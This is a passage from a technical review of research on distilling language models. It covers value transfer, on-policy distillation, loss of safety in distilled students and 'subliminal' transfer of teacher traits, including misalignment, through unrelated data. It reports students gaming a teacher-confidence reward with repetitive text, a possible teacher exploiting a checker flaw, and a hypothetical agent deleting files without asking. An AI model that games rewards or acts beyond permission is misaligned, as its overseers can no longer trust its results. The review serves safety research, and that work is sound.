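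Kwon and colleagues also replaced V with other signals from the same teacher. The last column gives each student's win rate against the TVKD student.

| Signal from the teacher | MT-Bench | Win rate against TVKD |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the token | 3.43 | 32.5% |
| Logit of the token | 3.61 | 37.2% |
| Average Q | 3.45 | 49.4% |
| Highest probability | 3.79 | 36.1% |
| Gap between the two highest probabilities | 3.90 | 48.8% |
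| V | 3.97 | 50% by definition |

The first two signals depend on which token the response contains, and both led to MT-Bench scores below the 3.70 from ordinary preference training. Kwon and colleagues argue that the scores were lower because such signals aren't shaping terms and so conflict with the preferences in the data. But a teacher's log-probabilities are one of the rewards that fit its behaviour, so in theory they should carry its preferences better than V does. A simpler explanation is that log-probabilities are never positive, so their sum penalises longer responses.

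The other signals don't fit the paper's explanation well either. Average Q did badly on MT-Bench, scoring 3.45, even though it depends only on the state and differs from V only by a measure of how spread out the teacher's probabilities are. In direct comparisons, however, it almost tied with TVKD. The gap between the two highest probabilities scored 3.90, although it measures only the teacher's confidence and isn't a value, since it ignores the offset in the logits.

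Some evidence does suggest that something the teacher gained from preference training reached the student. On the second dataset, Kwon and colleagues tried a teacher trained on example responses but not on preferences. Its student scored 3.73, slightly below the 3.77 from ordinary preference training, while the student of the preference-trained teacher scored 3.98.

The paper also reports that TVKD brought the student's V closer to the teacher's than ordinary preference training did, with a distance of 1.202 compared with 1.245. This reduction of about 3% was measured on preferred responses that the student had trained on, so it is weak evidence that the two models would value unfamiliar situations alike.

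### Inferring Q-values from the teacher's answers

Yu, Li and Zhang (2025) took a more direct approach, called Bellman Distill, in *Language Model Distillation*. The teacher answers about 12,500 prompts, and the student's logits serve as Q-values. Inverse Q-learning then adjusts the logits to account for the teacher's answers, with a penalty on large rewards.

To make this manageable, Yu and colleagues consider only the teacher's most probable tokens at each point, enough to cover 80% of its probability. This usually leaves very few. In a sample of text from a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, the top seven tokens covered at least 90%. They prove that covering a share p of the probability changes the best Q-values by at most

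−(γ / (1 − γ)) × ln p

For p = 0.8, this limit is 2.0 when γ is 0.9 and 22 when γ is 0.99. When γ is 1, the usual setting for text, there is no limit, so only experiments can justify the restriction.

A student with 500 million parameters nearly matched its teacher after the teacher's values were transferred to it. The student scored 27.8 on Rouge-L, which measures how much an answer overlaps with a reference answer, and the teacher scored 28.8. Ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers gave 24.7.

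Most of this gain probably didn't come from inferring values. Without the penalty on rewards, the later V terms cancel, as they did in *Beyond Imitation*, and the method becomes fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, with the student's probabilities rescaled to cover only the teacher's likely tokens. This version scored 27.4, so the penalty added 0.4. Keeping the penalty but allowing every token gave 26.6, so restricting the tokens added more, 1.2.

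### Transferring a change instead of a policy

A student can also learn from how training changed its teacher. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, with teachers that were often weaker than their students. Reinforcement learning takes less compute on a small model, so they wanted to train a small model this way and reuse the result in a larger one.

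Their method needs two versions of the small model, from before and after reinforcement learning. The student writes a response, and at each position both versions score the student's 16 most probable tokens. Each token's reward is the log of the later version's probability divided by the earlier version's. This is the same log-ratio that serves as an implicit reward in preference training. A penalty keeps the student close to its own starting point, and the ideal result is

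new student ∝ old student × (teacher after / teacher before)^(1/α)

where α is now the strength of the penalty.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that reinforcement learning has changed a small coding agent's probabilities for "Ask", "Delete" and "Skip" from 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 to 0.72, 0.19 and 0.09. A stronger student's probabilities are 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10. If the student copies the small agent, its probability of deleting nearly doubles, from 0.10 to 0.19. If it instead applies the log-ratio with α = 1, it multiplies its own probabilities by 2.40, 0.32 and 0.90, which gives 0.94, 0.02 and 0.04 after rescaling. The small agent is less careful than the student, but training made it more careful, and applying the same change makes the student more careful too.

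In the main experiment, the teacher had 1.5 billion parameters, and reinforcement learning had raised its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 28.5% to 51.3%. The student had 7 billion parameters and started at 56.7%. Ordinary on-policy distillation lowered its score to about 50%, while transferring the log-ratio raised it to 63.1%. Another student started at 72.5%, more than 20 points above the teacher, and still rose to 77.6%.

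These results support transferring the direction in which reinforcement learning changed the teacher. The teacher's probabilities combine what it learned from that training with the limitations of a small model. It had many of the same limitations before training, so dividing its new probabilities by its old ones removes much of the effect of those limitations. The results are also good evidence that an implicit reward can be useful outside the model it came from. Feng and colleagues justify the method by assuming that the teacher is optimal under a KL penalty. But they set that penalty to zero for teachers they trained themselves, so the log-ratio can't have been those teachers' exact reward, and a rough direction was apparently enough.

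Moving a student further towards what its teacher's training favoured doesn't always improve its performance. When Feng and colleagues trained a student on the first 6,000 tokens of each response instead of the first 2,000, it moved further in that direction, but its average score over two years of AIME was 45.6% instead of 48.8%. They suspect that late in a response the student writes text that is unfamiliar to both versions of the teacher, which makes the log-ratio large but unreliable.

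Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination*, tried to make students surpass their teachers. Each student started as an earlier version of its teacher, so applying the log-ratio once would only reproduce the teacher. Applying it more strongly left students below their teachers on all four pairs of models. Extending the change in the models' hidden states, the internal activations from which the logits are computed, produced students that approached or exceeded their teachers on every pair.

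One reason is that the output layer weakens part of the change. The 512 directions to which that layer responds most weakly contained 79.8% of the change in hidden states, measured by squared size, but accounted for only 30.0% of the change in logits. If some of the weakened change affects behaviour mainly in other situations, a log-ratio measured on familiar text could miss it. This is speculation, but worth testing before relying on log-ratios to transfer good conduct.

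These teachers were rewarded when an automatic checker accepted their final answers. A student that tries to find correct answers gets the same mathematics score as one that writes whatever usually satisfies the checker, because competition problems never change what the checker accepts. The score is therefore not evidence about the student's intent. If the teacher had learned to exploit a flaw in the checker, the log-ratio would include that too, but it would leave out any caution that both versions of the teacher share.

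### Values that assume the teacher's ability

A teacher's Q-value for an action depends on what the teacher would do next, so the same action may be worth much less to a student that can't follow it up. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) proves that moving towards the teacher can therefore make a student worse.

They consider a single choice and assume that the student's later behaviour stays the same. Let S(a) and T(a) be the student's and teacher's probabilities for action a, and let A(a) = ln(T(a)/S(a)). Let Q(a) be the expected reward if the student takes action a and then finishes the task itself. A small step of size ε towards the teacher changes the student's probabilities to

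S(a) × exp(εA(a)) / (a constant that makes them add up to 1)

Differentiating at ε = 0 shows that each probability changes at the rate S(a) × (A(a) − average A). Multiplying by Q(a) and adding up gives the rate at which the expected reward changes:

covariance of A and Q, over the student's choices

The reverse KL falls at a rate equal to the variance of A, which is never negative, so a small step brings the student closer to the teacher unless the two already match. The covariance can be positive or negative, and the step lowers the student's reward if the teacher favours actions that tend to go badly for the student.

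For example, a coding agent could merge the user's edits into a tidier folder or ask what to do. The teacher is good at merging and does it 80% of the time. The student merges 30% of the time and asks the other 70%. It succeeds in 20% of its merges and 90% of the time when it asks, so its overall success rate is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 69%. If it copied the teacher's probabilities exactly, the loss would be zero, but its success rate would fall to 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 34% and it would damage more files.

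Copying Q or V wouldn't avoid this problem, because the teacher assigns merging a high value for the same reason. A student with the teacher's reward and an accurate view of its own ability would ask instead. This is a practical reason to distinguish aims from values, since V combines the teacher's aims with its ability to achieve them.

Xu and colleagues reduce the problem by giving more weight to the teacher's corrections when they agree with the outcome. If a response is correct, training adjusts the tokens the teacher favoured more strongly and those it disfavoured more weakly. For a student with 1.7 billion parameters, this raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.7% to 46.2%, almost the same as the teacher's 46.4%. Reversing the rule lowered accuracy by 3.8 points on the three benchmarks used for that test, so agreement with the outcome mattered.

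In *When to Follow the Teacher*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) weight each of the teacher's actions by how much it would improve the student's expected reward. They estimate this from the outcomes of responses the student has already written. On AIME 2024, their student scored 2.4 points above the best alternative. They also give a counterexample showing that adding an ordinary reward term to distillation doesn't guarantee improvement.

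Both methods need a way to check outcomes. It is easy to check a mathematics answer, but much harder to check whether an agent acted with the right aims. A developer with a reliable check for aims could also use it to train the student directly.

### How reliably teachers score student text

Another problem with on-policy distillation is that the teacher has to score text it might never have written. In *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) had a student with 1.5 billion parameters begin solutions to competition problems, and a teacher with 32 billion take over after different numbers of tokens. The longer the student's part was, the less often the teacher reached the correct answer. The teacher's confidence, measured as the probability it gave to its most likely next token, also fell, but it stayed much higher on the teacher's own text.

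The fall was centred on about 7,400 tokens before on-policy distillation and about 7,000 after it, so training slightly shortened the useful stretch. When the teacher gives many tokens similar probabilities, its scores hardly distinguish a good next step from a bad one. This would explain why training on longer responses eventually stopped helping. Students trained on responses of up to 16,000 tokens scored 34.2% on AIME 2026, compared with 30.0% for those trained on responses of up to 39,000.

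Liu and colleagues added a reward for tokens that leave the teacher confident about what comes next. At 39,000 tokens, this raised the AIME 2026 score from 30.0% to 34.9%. But when they made the reward ten times stronger, students learned to write repetitive text, which made the teacher confident without solving the problem.

A teacher can also give confident scores that favour the wrong text. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a student with 1.7 billion parameters using a teacher with 4 billion. By the end, 99.4% of the student's answers ran into the length limit, compared with 2.1% of the teacher's, and 38% were severely repetitive, compared with none of the teacher's. The training loss had converged normally and accuracy had risen from 0.2% to 5.4%, so a developer would not have noticed the problem from either number.

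The fault was visible before training. Cui and colleagues ranked the untrained student's responses by how much more probability the teacher assigned them than the student did. The top-ranked responses were unusually long and repetitive, and hardly any were correct. This may be because repeated text is easy to predict, even for a model that wouldn't have started the repetition. With a different teacher and student, the top-ranked responses were shorter and more often correct, and training went well.

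Leaving out responses that hit the length limit raised the failing student's average accuracy from 10.2% to 13.2%. Starting with a student already trained on example solutions raised it to 16.4%. The teacher was the same in both cases, so the student's own text determined much of what it learned.

A teacher can behave well itself and still score a student's behaviour badly. For example, a teacher that never deletes files without asking may still give a high probability to "The folder is now clean" after the student has deleted them without asking. Testing the teacher's own behaviour wouldn't reveal this, so a developer hoping to transfer alignment would have to test how the teacher scores the student's mistakes.

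Cui and colleagues also found that successful training mainly made the student's existing abilities more reliable. With up to 1,024 attempts per problem, the original student solved 73 competition problems. The two trained students, given fewer attempts, solved 65 and 63 of these and no others. If the same is true of conduct, a student that occasionally asks for permission could learn to ask regularly, but the teacher would have nothing to reinforce in a student that never asks.

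### What the studies tested

The table lists the main tests in each study. None of them is an off-distribution test of alignment.

| Study | What the student learned from | Main tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rusu and colleagues | Q-values, best actions or probabilities | The Atari games used in training |
| Kwon and colleagues | Preferences, adjusted by the teacher's V | General questions, conversation, knowledge and reasoning |
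| Yu and colleagues | Q-values inferred from answers | Following instructions |
| Feng and colleagues | Log-ratio between two versions of the teacher | Competition mathematics |
| Li and colleagues | Change in the teacher's hidden states | Competition mathematics |
| Xu and colleagues | Teacher's scores, weighted by outcomes | Mathematics and code |
| Sabbaghi and colleagues | Teacher's actions, weighted by benefit to the student | Mathematics, code, biology and medicine |
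| Liu and colleagues | Teacher's scores and confidence | Mathematics and code |
| Cui and colleagues | Teacher's scores | Competition mathematics |

Some of these tests use unfamiliar material. Sabbaghi and colleagues, for example, included coding problems in seven programming languages, on which ordinary distillation did better than their own method. But these problems test whether an ability carries over, and a student could do well on them without sharing any of the teacher's aims.

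The closest thing to a test of conduct in Kwon and colleagues' benchmarks is TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Their TVKD student scored 29.9, almost the same as the 29.5 it scored before preference training. The teacher scored 4.2, but the teacher trained on the other dataset scored 30.3, so the measurement may be faulty. Either way, the student's score doesn't show that learning from the teacher's values made it more truthful.

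A direct test would train two student models from the same coding agent, one on its probabilities and one on its values, until they behaved alike on ordinary folders. The developer would then break the checking command, or have the user confirm a backup, and see which student still acted like the teacher.

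## Do distilled students stay safe outside their training data?

Value-transfer experiments have rarely measured safety, so most of the evidence comes from students that copy a teacher's text or probabilities. Researchers have tested these students on harmful requests, private data and moral questions that their training didn't cover, and found that many had become less safe.

A distilled student can behave unsafely outside its training data for three reasons, each with a different remedy. The training data may contain no examples of the teacher's safe behaviour, in which case the developer can add some. The student may be too small to reproduce the behaviour, which calls for a larger student. Or the student may have learned a different rule that fits the same examples, as the CoinRun agent did, and then neither a larger student nor more examples of the same kind will help. The student's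 size is unlikely to be the cause if it was safe before distillation or if another model of the same size is safe.

### From copied style to copied ability

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), the best-known early warning about imitation, concerned ability. The researchers trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. The students learned ChatGPT's style, and crowd workers rated their answers as competitive with ChatGPT's. But they learned little of its knowledge, and on tasks that the imitation data didn't cover well, they closed little or none of the gap between the original open model and ChatGPT.

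This pessimism about ability is now out of date. Students now learn from their teachers' written reasoning, and some of the students trained on mathematics in the previous section matched or passed their teachers. But the 2023 result also showed that students improve mainly on what the data covers. This still matters because developers usually choose distillation data to teach mathematics, code or instruction following, so the data often leaves out safe conduct.

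### Safety after training on reasoning

In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of turning a chat model into a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. The methods were fine-tuning on examples of reasoning, reinforcement learning, and distillation from a stronger reasoning model. The researchers tested open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and compared each with a matching chat model. The table shows average percentages for each group.

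| Measure | Chat models | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score, ordinary instructions | 17.7 | 41.9 | 31.4 | 20.3 |
| Stereotyped answers, ordinary instructions | 4.9 | 4.5 | 14.4 | 10.5 |
| Correct moral judgements | 59.1 | 25.7 | 53.3 | 52.5 |
| Refusals of ordinary moral questions | 0.5 | 82.7 | 15.8 | 32.0 |
| Refusals of questions about events after the training cut-off | 24.5 | 77.4 | 16.7 | 8.2 |

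Distillation did best on privacy. The prompts listed private details of five people, such as addresses and credit card numbers, then asked for one of those details. When the prompt also included three examples of an assistant giving such details away, the chat models leaked them 96.5% of the time and the distilled students 49.7%. With three examples of an assistant refusing, the rates were 22.4% and 5.1%. With no examples, however, the distilled students leaked the details 81.5% of the time, slightly less than the chat models' 86.3%.

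The distilled students refused 32% of moral questions that described an ordinary situation and asked whether someone had acted wrongly, though they should have answered them. Yet they refused only 8% of questions about events after their training cut-off, even though they couldn't have known the answers. On a set of harmful requests called HADES, the safety score was 80% for chat models but only 20% for distilled ones.

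Lack of capacity doesn't explain this, because chat models of matching size did better. The students could still refuse, but they refused the wrong requests, which suggests that they had learned a different rule for when to refuse. Their starting point may also explain it. According to DeepSeek's report on its R1 model (2025), the smallest distilled student began as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics model that had not gone through the chat model's training, so it may never have had the chat model's restraint. Kini and colleagues compare the students with chat models rather than with their teachers, so we can't tell which faults the students inherited.

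The fine-tuned group gives better evidence that training can remove restraint. It includes s1.1, a chat model fine-tuned on about 1,000 examples of reasoning written by R1, so s1.1 is also a distilled student in the usual sense. The group refused 83% of the moral questions and had the highest toxicity.

Kini and colleagues suggest using KL divergence from the chat model as a warning sign. The fine-tuned models diverged most from their chat models and had the worst results overall. But the measure worked badly within the distilled group. For the smallest distilled student, the divergence was about 350 on toxicity prompts, although the group's average toxicity hardly rose. It was only 27 on moral questions, where refusals rose from 0.5% to 32%.

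### Harmless data and the chat format

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test, because their students already refused most harmful requests. Each student was a chat model with 2 to 3 billion parameters that learned from a larger chat model of the same family, using about 15,000 harmless instructions. Half of the loss came from reference answers and half from the teacher's probabilities.

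They trained each student in two formats, plain text and the usual chat format, which uses special markers to show who is speaking. They then tested every student in the chat format. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each student complied with on the benchmark where it changed most.

| Student and benchmark | Before distillation | After plain-text training | After chat-format training |
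|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| Llama, HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 |

These students refused more often before distillation, so they didn't lack the capacity. The data contained nothing to refuse, so the teachers had no occasion to demonstrate refusal. But the same data did much less damage in plain text than in the chat format, so the missing examples can't be the whole explanation. The students may have learned to answer any message in the chat format.

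Tests in plain text support this. On SORRY-Bench, the students trained in plain text complied with harmful requests 13 to 21 percentage points more often than the original models when the requests were also in plain text. In the chat format, the change was between −1 and 3 points. Budathoki and colleagues suggest training in plain text and deploying in the chat format, but on this benchmark that mostly moved the damage to plain text, which a standard safety test wouldn't use.

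Fine-tuning on the reference answers alone, in the chat format, raised Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench to 53.2% and Qwen's on HarmBench to 31.9%. Distillation raised them about as much, so the teacher's probabilities weren't the main cause of the increase for these two students. The third student, Llama, had a larger increase on HarmBench with distillation (to 39.8%) than with fine-tuning (to 22.5%).

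In Budathoki and colleagues' results, the combination of the student's and teacher's formats seems to matter most. Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench was 51.4% when both used the chat format, 18.3% when only the student did, and 16.9% when only the teacher did. The researchers conclude instead that the student's format matters more than the teacher's.

They also examined the students' internal activations. Earlier work had found a "refusal direction", a pattern in a chat model's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Gemma's direction had a cosine similarity with the original of only 0.53 after chat-format training and 0.99 after plain-text training, where 1 means that the two directions are identical. For Llama, the similarity was 0.97 after plain-text training, and harmful and harmless requests were slightly further apart than before. Yet this Llama student complied with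 29.8% of the HarmBench requests, up from 12.2%. Apparently, a student can comply with a harmful request even when its activations still distinguish that request from harmless ones.

Adding refusals to the training data doesn't always solve the problem. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* describes training three open chat models on refusals by OpenAI's o1-mini. The refusals were collected using about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in several languages, written to trick a model into complying. On a different set of jailbreak prompts, all three students were tricked more often after training than before, by up to 16.6 percentage points. Since they had seen thousands of refusals, the most likely explanation is that they learned something narrower than the teacher's rule.

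### Reasoning without the teacher's restraint

A student can also learn to give the teacher's answers while explaining them less carefully. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained chat models to judge whether a question about demographic groups requires recognising a difference between them. For example, a Catholic diocese may prefer Catholic candidates for a director of religious education, but an employer shouldn't consider ethnicity when hiring a software engineer. For each of 4,800 training questions, the teacher, DeepSeek-Chat, received the correct answer and wrote a short explanation. The student, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, learned to write both the explanation and the answer.

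The student's accuracy rose from 39.0% to 68.2%, but on 26.8% of the test questions its explanation was more harmful than the original model's. The teacher's explanations had such faults on only 2.0%. In the paper's main example, the student correctly answers that a diocese may prefer Catholics, but then claims that Catholics have superior moral understanding. About two thirds of the harmful cases were severe, typically because the student no longer pointed out a harmful assumption that the original model had noticed.

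The student's unsafe explanations probably don't come from a lack of examples, since the training data contained plenty of restrained ones. Lack of capacity is also an unlikely cause, because further training made many of the explanations safer without lowering accuracy. The student may have learned to justify an answer in any way it could. The teacher always had the right answer before it started writing, along with instructions to avoid repeating harmful content. The student's training data included the resulting text but not those instructions.

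To repair the student, Pan and colleagues had the teacher write safer explanations for the 435 harmful cases and trained the student on them. Harmful cases fell to 119. However, they measured this reduction on the same test questions they used for the repair examples, so the student may have partly memorised them. The repaired student was significantly less toxic on two of four other benchmarks, but a classifier gave it higher hate-speech scores on two. Pan and colleagues attribute most of that increase to the classifier's mistakes.

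Giving the teacher stronger safety instructions from the start reduced the harmful cases from 435 to 182, but accuracy fell from 71.6% to 59.6% on questions where groups should be treated alike.

### Distillation from a safety teacher

Safety has transferred better when developers trained on prompts that bring out the teacher's safe behaviour. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) made a safety teacher from the student by adding the refusal direction to its activations at every token. This teacher refused both harmful and harmless requests.

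Training on everything this teacher did would have made the student useless, so Li and colleagues had the student respond to 100 harmful prompts and computed the reverse KL on only 50 tokens from the vocabulary. They chose the tokens that steering most consistently made more likely in the teacher than in the original model, such as "illegal" and "unethical".

Across seven safety benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's compliance with harmful requests fell from 4.6% to 1.5%. Its average score on five tests of general ability hardly changed, from 68.9% to 69.2%. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved much less, with compliance falling from 3.8% to 3.5%. The results were also sensitive to the choice of tokens. When Li and colleagues chose them from the unsteered Llama model's responses, they got mostly formatting tokens such as line breaks. The model's compliance on one benchmark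 rose from 1% to 75% because it had learned to insert blank lines instead of refusing.

In the successful version, the student learned a better rule than its teacher's. The teacher refused everything, but the student still answered ordinary requests. Training only on harmful prompts seems to have strengthened the student's existing ability to tell harmful requests from ordinary ones. Li and colleagues say that their method requires a model that can already refuse, so these results don't show that distillation can teach refusal to a model that lacks it.

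Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, used distillation to repair models that an attacker had corrupted. The attacker fine-tuned a safe model on a useful task, such as writing database queries, together with 1,500 harmful examples. To repair it, Guo and colleagues used two teachers. The original safe model supplied the target probabilities on harmful prompts, and the corrupted model supplied them on the useful task. (Despite the paper's title, the published algorithm has no step in which the student writes its own text.)

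After an attack in the chat format, a Llama model with 7 billion parameters complied with 62.1% of harmful requests, and the repair lowered this to 2.4% without harming its database queries. When Guo and colleagues switched to plain-text prompts, the repaired model's rate rose to 19.7%, which they describe as a limit on how robust such repairs can be. But the original safe model, which was the teacher, complied with 18.6% of the same kind of requests in plain text. In a third format, both models complied with 0.9%. The student had therefore come very close to its teacher in all three formats, including plain text, where the teacher was weak.

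This is some of the best evidence that a student can stay as safe as its teacher beyond the format used in training. The student had an advantage, though, because it was a fine-tuned copy of that teacher and shared most of its background. The transfer also depended on the format of the repair. When Guo and colleagues repaired the damage from the same attack using 6,500 plain-text examples, the model still complied with 26.0% of harmful requests in the chat format, compared with 1.7% for its teacher. With only 512 examples, it complied with 41.6%, so more data helped but left a large gap. The other repair showed that the student could refuse in the chat format, so either it needed examples in that format or it had learned a rule that depended too much on plain text.

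### Matching internal representations

Another approach is to copy how a teacher represents its inputs. Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025) tried this with image classifiers in *BIRD*. They wanted students trained only on clean images to recognise blurred or noisy ones, with help from a teacher that could already handle many kinds of damage.

Their method compares which images each model treats as similar. For a batch of images, let K(i, j) be the similarity between the teacher's internal representations of images i and j, and let L(i, j) be the same for the student. After centring the representations so that each feature averages zero, the comparison is

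CKA = sum of K(i, j) × L(i, j) / √(sum of K(i, j)² × sum of L(i, j)²)

where the sums run over all pairs of images. CKA, short for centred kernel alignment, is 1 when the two tables of similarities have the same pattern. The individual activations don't have to match, and the two models can have layers of different sizes. The student's loss is

α × ordinary task loss + (1 − α) × (1 − CKA)

where α sets the balance between the two parts.

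The teachers learned from a simpler set of images than the students, and the tests used four kinds of damage outside the 15 in the teachers' training. In one comparison, the teacher was trained on 10 categories and the student on 100. Copying the teacher's similarities raised the student's accuracy by 4.5 percentage points on average. This closed 32.6% of the gap to a student trained directly on damaged images, compared with 16.2% for the next best method. Matching the teacher's individual activations helped less in every comparison. Copying similarities also helped a student 25 times the size of its teacher.

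Some of the desired behaviour transferred here even though every training image was clean, so the data contained no examples of it. The teacher's internal similarities carried information that its answers on those images would not have shown. This is encouraging when a developer can't anticipate every situation, but the method requires access to the teacher's internals.

Robustness to blur is much simpler than good conduct, however. The right label for a photograph stays the same when someone blurs it, so the student only has to ignore the change. A coding agent has to ignore some changes, such as a new folder name, and respond to others, such as news that the user has a backup. According to the abstract of the 2026 conference version of *BIRD*, the method also improved language models' safety when combined with direct preference optimisation. That result is closer to conduct, but it doesn't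 show whether the models learned why refusal is appropriate or only learned to refuse.

### How much of the teacher does a student acquire?

Students that copy only outputs may end up quite different from their teachers, even when they have the capacity to match them exactly. Mason-Williams and colleagues tested this by giving students the same architecture and initial weights as their teachers. In their experiment with Shakespeare's text, a model trained without the teacher chose a different next character from it 24.6% of the time. A student whose loss put 90% of the weight on matching the teacher still disagreed with it 18.2% of the time. Lack of capacity can't account for this remaining disagreement. Capacity did have some effect, since a student half as wide disagreed 21.4% of the time.

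The training data can also limit what transfers. In one image experiment, the teacher classified 99.98% of its training images correctly, so its outputs on them were almost the same as the labels. Distillation reduced disagreement on new images only from 15.3% to 15.1%. Mason-Williams and colleagues then trained a teacher on randomly altered images, which lowered its training accuracy to 84%. Distillation from this teacher reduced disagreement from 19.6% to 13.6%. A student learns something new from a teacher's outputs only where they differ from what the student would learn anyway. Similarly, if no training folder contains unsaved edits, a coding agent's outputs won't show the special care it takes with them.

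Larger students copied more of the teacher's predictions, especially its errors. When Mason-Williams and colleagues widened their Shakespeare student from a tenth of the teacher's width to the full width, the gain in agreement grew about 2.4 times on the teacher's correct predictions and more than five times on its errors. Part of this difference is probably unavoidable, because models trained on the same text already agree on many correct predictions, which leaves less room for agreement to rise. Still, a larger student isn't necessarily safer if the teacher behaves badly.

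Even students that behave like their teachers may work differently inside. In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) compared the circuits (groups of components that together carry out a task) in GPT-2 and DistilGPT2, a student with half as many layers. The student had merged some of the teacher's components, dropped others, and often relied more heavily on those that remained. Some of this reorganisation is necessary because the student is smaller, but it means the student can match the teacher on familiar inputs by a different computation, and the two computations may give different answers on unfamiliar inputs.

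Training a model to copy another model's outputs can change its behaviour without removing its underlying abilities. Research on unlearning, which is training that tries to remove an unwanted ability such as knowledge useful for making weapons, provides an example. Unlearning often only suppresses the ability, and a little further training brings it back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found that the ability returned in this way even after they trained a model to imitate one that had never learned the unwanted material.

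Lee and colleagues then trained a student with random initial weights on the outputs of a model that had undergone unlearning. The student acquired the model's visible behaviour without the suppressed ability, and was much harder to retrain towards that ability. It could have learned the ability from suitable data, but the teacher's outputs never displayed it. They also developed a version that needs less compute, in which the student starts as a copy of the teacher with noise added to its weights. More noise makes the unlearning more robust but requires more training to recover the useful abilities.

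This is useful when the teacher's hidden dispositions are dangerous, but some hidden dispositions are valuable, such as caution that appears only when a command is about to destroy someone's work. If the training data never brings out that caution, a student that starts from random weights is unlikely to learn it. A pretrained student may already have some caution, which distillation could weaken, as it did in the experiments with harmless instructions. However, a student can sometimes acquire a behaviour that is absent from its training data, because some traits can pass through data that seems unrelated to them.

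## Can a student inherit traits that its training data does not show?

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a student language model can pick up a teacher model's preference for owls from lists of numbers. The teacher's system prompt, the text a developer places before a conversation, includes an instruction such as "You love owls". The teacher continues short lists of numbers, and a filter discards every reply that contains anything else. The student starts as a copy of the same model and trains on the remaining lists, without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the owl.

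The effect can be large. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a teacher that loved cats. After training on about 25,800 lists, one of their students named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time. More worryingly, Cloud and colleagues also found that students of misaligned teachers became misaligned after training on numbers, code or written reasoning, as Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*.

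Several controls rule out simpler explanations. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model didn't acquire the preference. When Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers across a teacher's replies, keeping every number but destroying the order, transfer fell sharply in GPT-4.1 nano. But the order isn't always essential. In Pythia, a much smaller model, Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn independently at matching frequencies, and 40–92% of the transfer remained.

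The most informative control used a different student model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. It should have passed if the lists had contained a hint about owls that any model could learn.

### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why the starting point matters. Suppose the teacher and student begin with the same parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The teacher takes one gradient step, which changes its parameters in the direction that lowers its loss fastest. That loss could measure how rarely the teacher names owls. The student then takes one gradient step towards matching the teacher's outputs, on any inputs. If both steps are small enough, the student's step can't raise the student's loss on that same measure.

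A model with two parameters, a and b, illustrates this. Its tendency to name owls is a + b, and its score for the number 7 is 2a − b. The teacher and student both start with a and b at 0. Training the teacher to name owls more often raises both of its parameters to 0.1, which also raises its score for 7 to 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The student is then trained to match that score by minimising half the squared error. After one step with a learning rate of 0.1, the student's a has changed by 0.1 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.02 and its b by −0.01, so its tendency to name owls has risen from 0 to 0.01.

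The result would be the same if both models used b − 2a as the score for 7. The teacher's score would then fall to −0.1, and lowering the student's score towards that value would again raise a by 0.02 and lower b by 0.01. But if only the student used b − 2a and the teacher still used 2a − b, the student would lower a and raise b to bring its score closer to 0.1, and its tendency to name owls would fall to −0.01.

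For the general case, let u be the direction in which the teacher moved and ε the distance. Let J(x) be the matrix that gives the effect of each parameter on the outputs for input x. The teacher's outputs then shift by about εJ(x)u. With a squared-error loss and a learning rate of η,

student's step = ηε × average of J(x)ᵀJ(x)u

u · (student's step) = ηε × average of |J(x)u|²

The second line measures how far the student moves in the teacher's direction. It is an average of squares, so it can't be negative, and it is zero only if the teacher's change leaves its outputs the same on every training input. For a loss based on probabilities, such as KL divergence, the squares are weighted, but the argument still works. If the two models started from different parameters, the expression would contain two different matrices and could have either sign.

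The theorem gives the direction in which the student moves, but no minimum distance. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem is also local, so it doesn't guarantee that later steps will keep moving the student towards the teacher. The theorem also assumes that the trait is in the teacher's parameters. It therefore doesn't directly cover the best-known experiment, in which the teacher's preference for owls comes only from its system prompt and its parameters are the same as the student's.

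### From one step to many

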